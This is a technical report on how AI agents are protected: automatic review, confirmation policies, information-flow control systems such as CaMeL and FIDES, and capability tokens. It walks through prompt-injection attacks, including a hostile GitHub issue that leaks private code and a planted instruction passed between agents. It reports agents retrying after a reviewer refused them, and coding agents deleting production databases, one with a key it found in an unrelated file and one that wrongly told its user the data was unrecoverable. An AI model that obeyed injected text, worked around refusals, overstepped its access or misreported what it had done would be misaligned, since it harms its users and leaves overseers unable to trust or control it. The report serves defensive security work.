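OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with automatic review differently. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to act outside it. Of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

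A person who would have seen 720 prompts now sees three, and has a realistic chance of reading them properly. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so the protection it provides depends on where OpenAI's customers set the sandbox's boundary. Claude's auto mode, by contrast, reviews shell commands even when they stay inside the project.

On artificial test cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different cases. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had approved themselves. That shows it will rarely annoy users, but some of those requests may have been dangerous ones that users approved out of habit.

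Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to ever offer guarantees. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises customers who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. For its own staff, OpenAI similarly lets Codex contact expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

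The agent also has to accept a refusal and not try to get round it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after the reviewer has refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the software the agent was using, Astra tried to get round it in 19 percent of runs and Sol in 64 percent.

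### When the model decides whether to ask

OpenAI's agents also follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. This policy relies on the model to recognise when confirmation is needed, whereas in Claude Code's original design the program paused certain actions regardless of the model's judgement.

OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. The table gives the share of runs with each harmful outcome.

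| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only slightly, mainly because Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with. It had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks. One likely reason is that a model has no basis for requesting permission when it fails to detect that an action will disclose data. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so Astra's results are one release old.

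Permission becomes harder to judge when an agent keeps working for days. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, a dot completed a series of related tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed between them without the user saying so. It exceeded its permission in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. None of these violations was severe. The reviewer for dots was weakest where it was unclear what the user had authorised, a problem Anthropic also found in its own classifier.

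Astra also has a monitor that checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. It was developed from the safeguards that OpenAI tested retrospectively on the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex and have the user review it. For customers who build directly on OpenAI's models, the task stops instead.

### How well newer models resist injections

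Before any reviewer is involved, the model itself may ignore an attacker's instructions. Anthropic reported that 5 to 6 percent of attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which is now an older model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for vulnerability to such attacks.

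Anthropic then commissioned Trajectory Labs to test newer models with 72 attack scenarios, running each ten times. OpenAI had Gray Swan test Astra against a separate set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | Trajectory Labs | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with automatic review | Trajectory Labs | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
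| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |

The Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. With all permission checks off, 0.09 percent of attacks on them succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Automatic review made a clear difference for Sol, because 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards, so the gap may have narrowed.

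The attackers in this test had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and couldn't adjust them to the newer models, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI did let an attacking model refine its emails against dots, and none of 2,638 attempts succeeded. But OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks from the same family of models, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. Human testers found some weaknesses in dots, usually after a lot of preparation or where the user had given very permissive instructions.

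An agent's task can affect its vulnerability to attack as much as its model does. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1 percent of the time. Results from coding tests may therefore not apply once a company lets its coding agent use a browser.

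### Which decisions to give to a person

Confirmation works best when prompts are rare, the action is hard to undo, and the person can understand what will happen and judge whether it should happen. A large refund to a customer's new bank account is a good candidate because the support agent would seldom propose one, the money may be impossible to recover, and a manager who knows the account can tell whether the request makes sense.

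Making permission prompts rare isn't enough, since the testers who met a dangerous command early in a session still approved it about 83 percent of the time. The person also has to understand the request. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes temporary files, which an office worker using Claude Cowork probably wouldn't understand. "Delete these 340 files from the Finance folder" would be a better prompt for that person, if the list comes from the system and not from the agent's own description.

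For actions that fail these tests, a fixed limit or an automatic reviewer is usually better. Sending a password file to an unknown server is almost never right, so the network should block it rather than let someone approve it by mistake. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

Permission prompts also need someone to answer them. Claude Code can run scheduled jobs, called routines, which normally start in auto mode with nobody watching. If a routine reaches an action that still needs approval, or the classifier blocks it too many times, the prompt waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A job that stops at two in the morning may therefore sit idle until the office opens. That delay is reasonable before a change to a customer database, but few teams would accept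 it for installing a package.

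## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow tracking can allow or block some tool calls by applying a fixed rule to the labels on the data involved. Those calls don't need a person to answer a permission prompt or an automatic reviewer, which sometimes misjudges an action. The rule ignores how a message is worded, so more persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both research systems from 2025, apply this idea to agents. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

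### Labels and the flow rule

The underlying theory comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it for FIDES by giving each value two labels:

- The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the value.
- The secrecy label is public or secret. A more detailed version lists the people who may read the value.

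The labels form a lattice, which is an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. Trusted data can go anywhere that untrusted data can, but not the other way round. The symbol ⊔, called the join, gives the label for combined data. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, then

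ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

z takes the lower trust level and the higher secrecy level of its sources. A summary of an untrusted public web page and a trusted secret contract is therefore untrusted and secret. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the system normally labels each output with the join of the labels on all the text the model is working from (its context).

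A tool call runs only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here ℓ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and ℓᵢ is the label of the i-th argument. The tool's policy sets π and πᵢ, the most restrictive labels allowed for the context and the i-th argument. The policy for a payment tool might require a trusted context and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted reference line.

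*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reduces most practical policies to two conditions. A tool that changes something important, such as a password, needs a trusted context. A tool that sends data out can run either in a trusted context or when every recipient is allowed to read the data. These conditions let a user share a secret on purpose while preventing an injection from making the agent share one.

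When labels list readers, combined data may go only to people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from June 2026, gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

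{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first.

This helps with the customer-support agent, because a network allowlist can't stop it from replying to a hostile customer. Suppose the company labels each account record as readable only by the account holder and staff. If one customer's ticket tricks the agent into opening another customer's record, only staff may read everything in the agent's context, so the rule blocks the reply. A narrow enough credential could also have kept the agent from opening the other customer's record. The company would have to clear the agent's context between tickets, or the rule would soon block legitimate replies.

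### The hostile issue in a public repository

Microsoft's main example is an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025 on coding assistants connected to GitHub. A user's agent can read both a public code repository and a private one. An attacker opens an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, asking for information from the private one to be added as a comment. GitHub's connector labels public repositories as public and untrusted, and private ones as private and trusted. The labels change as follows:

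| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle the issue | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent obeys the issue and reads the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post the material as a comment | None | The policy blocks the comment |

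The policy forbids an agent from writing to a public place when its context contains both untrusted and private data. By the third step, the attacker has fooled the model and the agent has read material it had no reason to read, but the policy stops it from publishing that material. The check would work equally well against a new attack. If the agent had read only public material, it could have posted its comment without approval, so an attacker could still make it post something foolish or misleading.

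GitHub's connector also labels everything in private repositories as trusted, which is a rough assumption. A malicious employee, or an outsider using an employee's account, could file a hostile issue there, and its integrity label would still mark it as trusted.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

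1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the email and records where it came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address was derived from the email.
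4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient against the policy. A known address passes. For an unknown one, the system can ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model finishes before the email is opened. It can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against that substitution, so CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check.

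CaMeL's labels record each value's sources and permitted readers, and its policies are small functions that allow or deny a call. In a simulated bank, for example, the agent may change the account password only if the new password came from the user. Willison points out that the separation also helps privacy, because the planning model never sees the user's documents. A company could therefore run that model in the cloud and keep the reading model, which can be smaller, on its own computers. But CaMeL needs extra model calls and sometimes has to regenerate a faulty program, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

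### How FIDES hides what the agent reads

The FIDES planner works step by step like an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. FIDES controls what enters the planner's context. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's current label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool, receives a name such as "#read_emails_0", and passes that name to the messaging tool. FIDES replaces the name with the emails' text only when the message is sent. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its context stays trusted. The policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message body.

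If the planner needs to work with the hidden text, it can have a separate model without tools summarise it into another variable. It can also read the text directly, but its context then takes on the text's label, which may rule out later actions.

For some decisions, the planner needs only one fact. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone emails to request a meeting, the planner can have the separate model answer yes or no to whether an email contains such a request. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but limited to one bit, which is too small to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it. The separate model then extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false entry, but couldn't turn the request into an email or a payment.

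### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides instructions for that goal in data the agent will read. AgentDojo then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

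Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions inside it. It carried out none with the checks on, although AgentDojo's scorer counted three apparent successes that were not real on inspection.

An ordinary agent with labels and policy checks but no variables also stopped every attack, so hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under the same protection. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

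| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion falls from 84 percent to 42 percent with simple label tracking and to 50 percent with FIDES. Some of the losses are intended. Many bank tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a policy that allowed payments based on any file's instructions would also allow payments based on an attacker's file. Other losses come from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent.

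The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

Other groups' reruns of CaMeL show a similar drop in completed tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran it on the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of bank tasks it completes.

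*SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans before it reads, and measures the effects of planning and labels separately. With planning alone, the agent completed 53 percent of tasks and 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding flow control based on the labels cut completed tasks to 29 percent and successful attacks to zero. That is a large loss of completed tasks for a small gain in security, at least on this benchmark. The labels would be more useful where attackers concentrate on changing data, such as a payee's account number, because planning in advance doesn't prevent that.

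### Approvals in place of lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think these comparisons make flow control look worse than it is. They argue that in practice, companies make an undefended agent ask a person before each important action rather than let it act freely. A fairer test would give every agent the same access to a person and count how often it asks.

This test used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a new planner called PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA uses FIDES's enforcement and also shows the model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can plan around them.

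| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asking only when a check fails | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

Across all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES needed about 19. With the newer o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7 percent of tasks when a person could approve blocked calls. Many of the tasks that flow control appears to prevent can therefore be completed with a person's permission.

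PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, or declare it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require an important action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

On WASP, a benchmark that attacks browser agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and asked for no approvals. It completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in all eight combinations of model and site, partly because hidden instructions no longer distracted it. The tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, so the agent never had to read what other users had written, which most office jobs require.

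The count of approvals is based on the assumption that the person stops every attack, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users may do better with fewer prompts that each show where the data came from, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this on real users. Endorsement also makes a single mistake more harmful, because a user who endorses the to-do email without noticing a hidden instruction has approved whatever the agent does with that email.

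### Microsoft's release and its prototypes

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once it is on, the default is to hide untrusted tool results in variables and have a second model summarise them. Developers can turn the hiding off and rely on the policy checks alone, which is simpler to debug and avoids the extra model call.

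The May article examines a variant of the repository attack in which the hostile issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it. The comment tool accepts only public data, even when the context is trusted. This is stricter than letting a trusted context release secrets, because even a user who wants to post private text is blocked or has to confirm. The stricter rule seems sensible for a tool that publishes to the whole internet.

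In June, Microsoft described prototypes for existing products. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and put labels in a part of each message that older software ignores. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to what it returns. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can enforce policies on some of that server's tools, but only when an experimental setting is turned on. It doesn't yet support other servers.

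Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels for tools that don't produce them. Somebody has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from its inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy. This work is manageable for five tools but becomes a serious project with two hundred. For tools that haven't been set up this way, Microsoft suggests a cruder method that treats results from the open web as untrusted and results from any service that requires a login as private.

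### Agents that pass work to other agents

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, with one coordinating the rest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this arrangement can break CaMeL even when every agent uses it.

One example system has a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handle the text as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. The coordinator then writes the messaging agent a request that includes the summary. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model reads the whole request as trusted. It plans both a Slack message to Julie and an email to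 the attacker.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Such data must instead be passed as a variable, which keeps its labels and is never shown to the receiving planner. This is a fixed rule, whereas Claude Code's auto mode uses its classifier to assess delegated tasks.

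Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that splits each setting's tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each model. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for much of the 12.9 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence, although the attacks did not adapt to it.

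On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. None of these runs used data policies, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Adding rules on who may receive which data would probably lower completion rates further.

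### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL discovers a policy violation only when the program reaches the offending call. By then the agent may have spent an hour on earlier steps, or changed things that somebody has to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, examines the plan first:

1. It turns the planning model's program into a map of every path the program could take.
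2. It marks which values on each path could come from an untrusted source.
3. A model checker, a program that searches all the paths, tests them against the policies.
4. If a path breaks a policy, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

A typical policy reads

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every step of every path". The policy requires the recipient to be trusted whenever the program sends a direct message. This notation can also express requirements about order, which are hard to express with CaMeL's checks on single calls. A security team could require an agent to get human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and to eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

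CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo for tools that change something. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks remain necessary. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a simulated security team's work, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose those seven to need rules that CaMeL cannot enforce, so the result shows what the notation can express but is little evidence of how often real plans go wrong in these ways.

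Rules about whole plans could help with composite violations, but only if someone foresees the forbidden combination. CaMeLoT can also reject a safe plan because its map simplifies loops.

### Wrong labels and gaps in the tracking

A flow rule doesn't protect against mistakes in the labels. Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. The agent may then read a hostile web page and keep its trusted status, while the developer believes the agent is protected because FIDES is on. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would interrupt more harmless work.

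Policies have a similar weakness because, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges, users have to write and maintain them. Willison, who otherwise admires the design, says that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". Good defaults for common tools would help, and Microsoft has begun writing some for GitHub, but only the company using the agent knows, for example, that its price list is confidential until Friday.

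The tracking software can also miss a flow. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret determines whether a variable changes, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the change happens. A program can therefore reveal whether an account balance is above some amount through a variable still labelled public. This looks hard to exploit because an attacker can't write CaMeL's program directly. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak a secret one bit at a time when it retries after a failure, since each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it.

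FIDES has a related gap by design. It tracks the data that goes into each call but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would require banning almost every visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such holes. An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo bank tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the agent's plan had marked untrusted data as trusted, which the language permits. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and placed checks on the sensitive tools.

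### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only become more restrictive as data accumulates. In Agent Framework, once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes it. An agent that reads email all morning could end up needing permission to do anything important. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a planner lost its trusted status by listing Slack channels, even though the user had already named the one it needed.

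The main answer is to hide data in variables, which works best when the planner does not need to read the data. Endorsement is another option. Microsoft is also considering labels that apply to individual messages or expire when the agent condenses its history. Expiry would need care, because the condensed history can still contain an attacker's instruction in different words.

### False answers and harmful requests

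An attacker can also corrupt an answer without causing any forbidden action. If one of the three emails tells the summarising model to produce an empty summary, the agent sends the right colleague an empty message, and every check passes. A stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but the agent could then never summarise outside email. Costa and colleagues discounted some apparent attack successes that changed text in this way. These might be the most harmful attacks in the benchmark for someone who makes decisions from the agent's summaries.

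Unintentional errors can have the same effect. In the maintenance tests, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The coordinator had fixed its plan in advance and carried on as if the data were correct.

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is honest, so they initially label even a harmful request from the user as trusted. A policy that lets an agent release secrets when its context is trusted would have let the deceived Anthropic employee's agent send out the cloud keys.

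### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't plan a request such as "Do the tasks due today on my to-do list" until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as this type, including over 40 percent of those in the bank and Slack settings. In the multi-agent tests, most failures occurred because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step its program didn't contain.

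FIDES can limit what the planner learns to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. CaMeL can include branches in its program, so that it does one thing if an email contains an invoice and another if it doesn't. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises. An attacker can't add a branch but can choose between the existing ones, for example by drawing a fake button that makes the agent take a dangerous path meant for another situation. The paper calls this branch steering.

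*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds with COBRA, a system that uses approved maps of a website to tell its operations apart. This resembles the narrower network rule for the file-sharing service. COBRA can't yet judge the meaning of free text, nor can it yet control programs that bypass its network proxies. The paper suggests training planners for this kind of work, because listing more contingencies in their instructions has limits. A better planner would complete more tasks, but attackers could try to trigger any branch it adds to handle a legitimate surprise.

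## Limiting what a credential can do: coding agents that deleted production databases

Data labels restrict where an agent can send what it has read. They help much less when an agent with valid access deletes something by mistake, because there may be no untrusted data to block. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted at least three production databases, which hold live customer data. In each case, the system accepted the agent's access as valid.

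### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, which SaaStr says he backed up with eleven warnings in capital letters. After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used a single database for testing and for real use, which gave the agent direct access to the live data.

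The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent erased the production system of DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of coursework, along with the automatic snapshots. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Amazon's cloud support helped him restore everything in about 24 hours. Neither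 account mentions the agent ignoring an instruction.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On April 24, 2026, the coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent looked for a key, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the production volume in nine seconds. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains.

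The agent had instructions not to guess and not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule didn't literally cover a database, though its purpose was clear enough. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's post for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

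All three organisations got their data back because a copy survived, but none of them could count on that when the deletion happened. A backup is much safer if the agent's credential can't delete it.

### What the platforms changed

Crane complained that every Railway key gave full control of the account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed but that Railway's process for creating keys hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds of key, called tokens, that customers can create in the Railway dashboard. An account token covers everything the user can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging.

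Both men are partly right. A project token for staging would probably have stopped the deletion. But PocketOS wanted the key to manage domains, which usually belong to the live service. A project token for production might still have let the agent delete the production volume. Railway's three dashboard tokens limit where the holder can act, but its documentation lists no way to limit them to particular actions, such as changing domains.

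Railway also made the mistake easier to undo. It already kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its dashboard, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for API deletions.

Replit separated its test and live databases. According to Replit, the agent can now change only the test database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When the user publishes the app, any changes the agent made to the structure of the test database still reach the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection here again depends on a person reading a prompt.

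### A token for one database, read-only, for ten minutes

Suppose PocketOS had given its agent a capability token to investigate the mismatched credential. The token would have covered the staging database, allowed only reads and expired after ten minutes. The service would have checked all three limits on every request.

| The agent's request | With the account key | With the capability token |
|---|---|---|
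| Read a table in staging | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete the staging volume | Allowed | Refused: wrong action |
| Delete the production volume | Allowed | Refused: wrong action and wrong database |
| Read the staging table the next day | Allowed | Refused: expired |

The expiry time matters when someone leaves a token in a file and an agent finds it weeks later. By itself, it would not have stopped a nine-second deletion.

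A narrow token also offers little protection if the agent can get hold of a broad key. Nobody had given the PocketOS agent the key it used. The company would have had to keep that key out of any file the agent could read, or have a separate program hold it and make approved requests for the agent. Railway's connection for AI tools takes a similar approach. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the tool gets a short-lived token that it doesn't store on disk. Abdelwahab writes that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

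The same token would have prevented the SaaStr deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent from building the app, which required writing test data. Test and live data shared one database, so any token that allowed this work would have exposed at least some live data. Replit had to put test and live data in separate databases before a narrow credential could be of much use.

### Passing on less authority

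An agent often hands part of its work to another agent or a tool. The basic rule is that a delegate's authority must be a subset of its delegator's:

A(delegate) ⊆ A(delegator)

Here A is the set of actions that someone may take on particular resources. An agent that can only read two tables may let a helper read one of them, but it can't let the helper delete either. Without this rule, an agent could gain new powers by creating a helper. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation".

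Railway's login for outside apps follows the rule. If an app asks for administrator access but the user who approves it is an ordinary member, Railway gives the app only a member's access.

A macaroon is a token with this rule built in, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short signature. Anyone who has both can compute the signature, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key. The service starts with a secret key K and uses each signature as the key for the next:

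s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "database = staging")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "expires at 14:10")

The agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but not the earlier signatures. If it wants a helper to see only the bookings table, it can add a restriction without contacting the service:

s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "table = bookings")

The helper gets the longer list and s₄. When the helper makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₄ and checks that the request meets every restriction.

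If the helper removes the last restriction, it needs s₃ to match the shorter list, but it can't derive s₃ from s₄. Adding "action = write" doesn't help either, because the service would then require the request to be both a read and a write. The agent still holds s₃, so its own authority stays the same. To use macaroons with Railway's ordinary keys, PocketOS would have had to put its own proxy in front of Railway to check the macaroons.

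### The confused deputy and the stolen token

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it wrote debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system could not determine whose request the compiler was carrying out.

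With capabilities, the user would have to hand over permission to write the file along with its name, which someone without permission for the billing file could not do.

An agent that follows an injected instruction is in the same position as the compiler, because the attacker names the target and the user's credential provides the permission. The PocketOS incident involved no attacker, but the mismatch was similar because the agent used permission meant for web domains on a database.

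Most API keys are bearer tokens, which means a service accepts them from whoever presents them. Railway's API therefore treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. A thief can also use a copied token until it expires or someone cancels it, and agents used exposed credentials this way in the Hugging Face intrusion.

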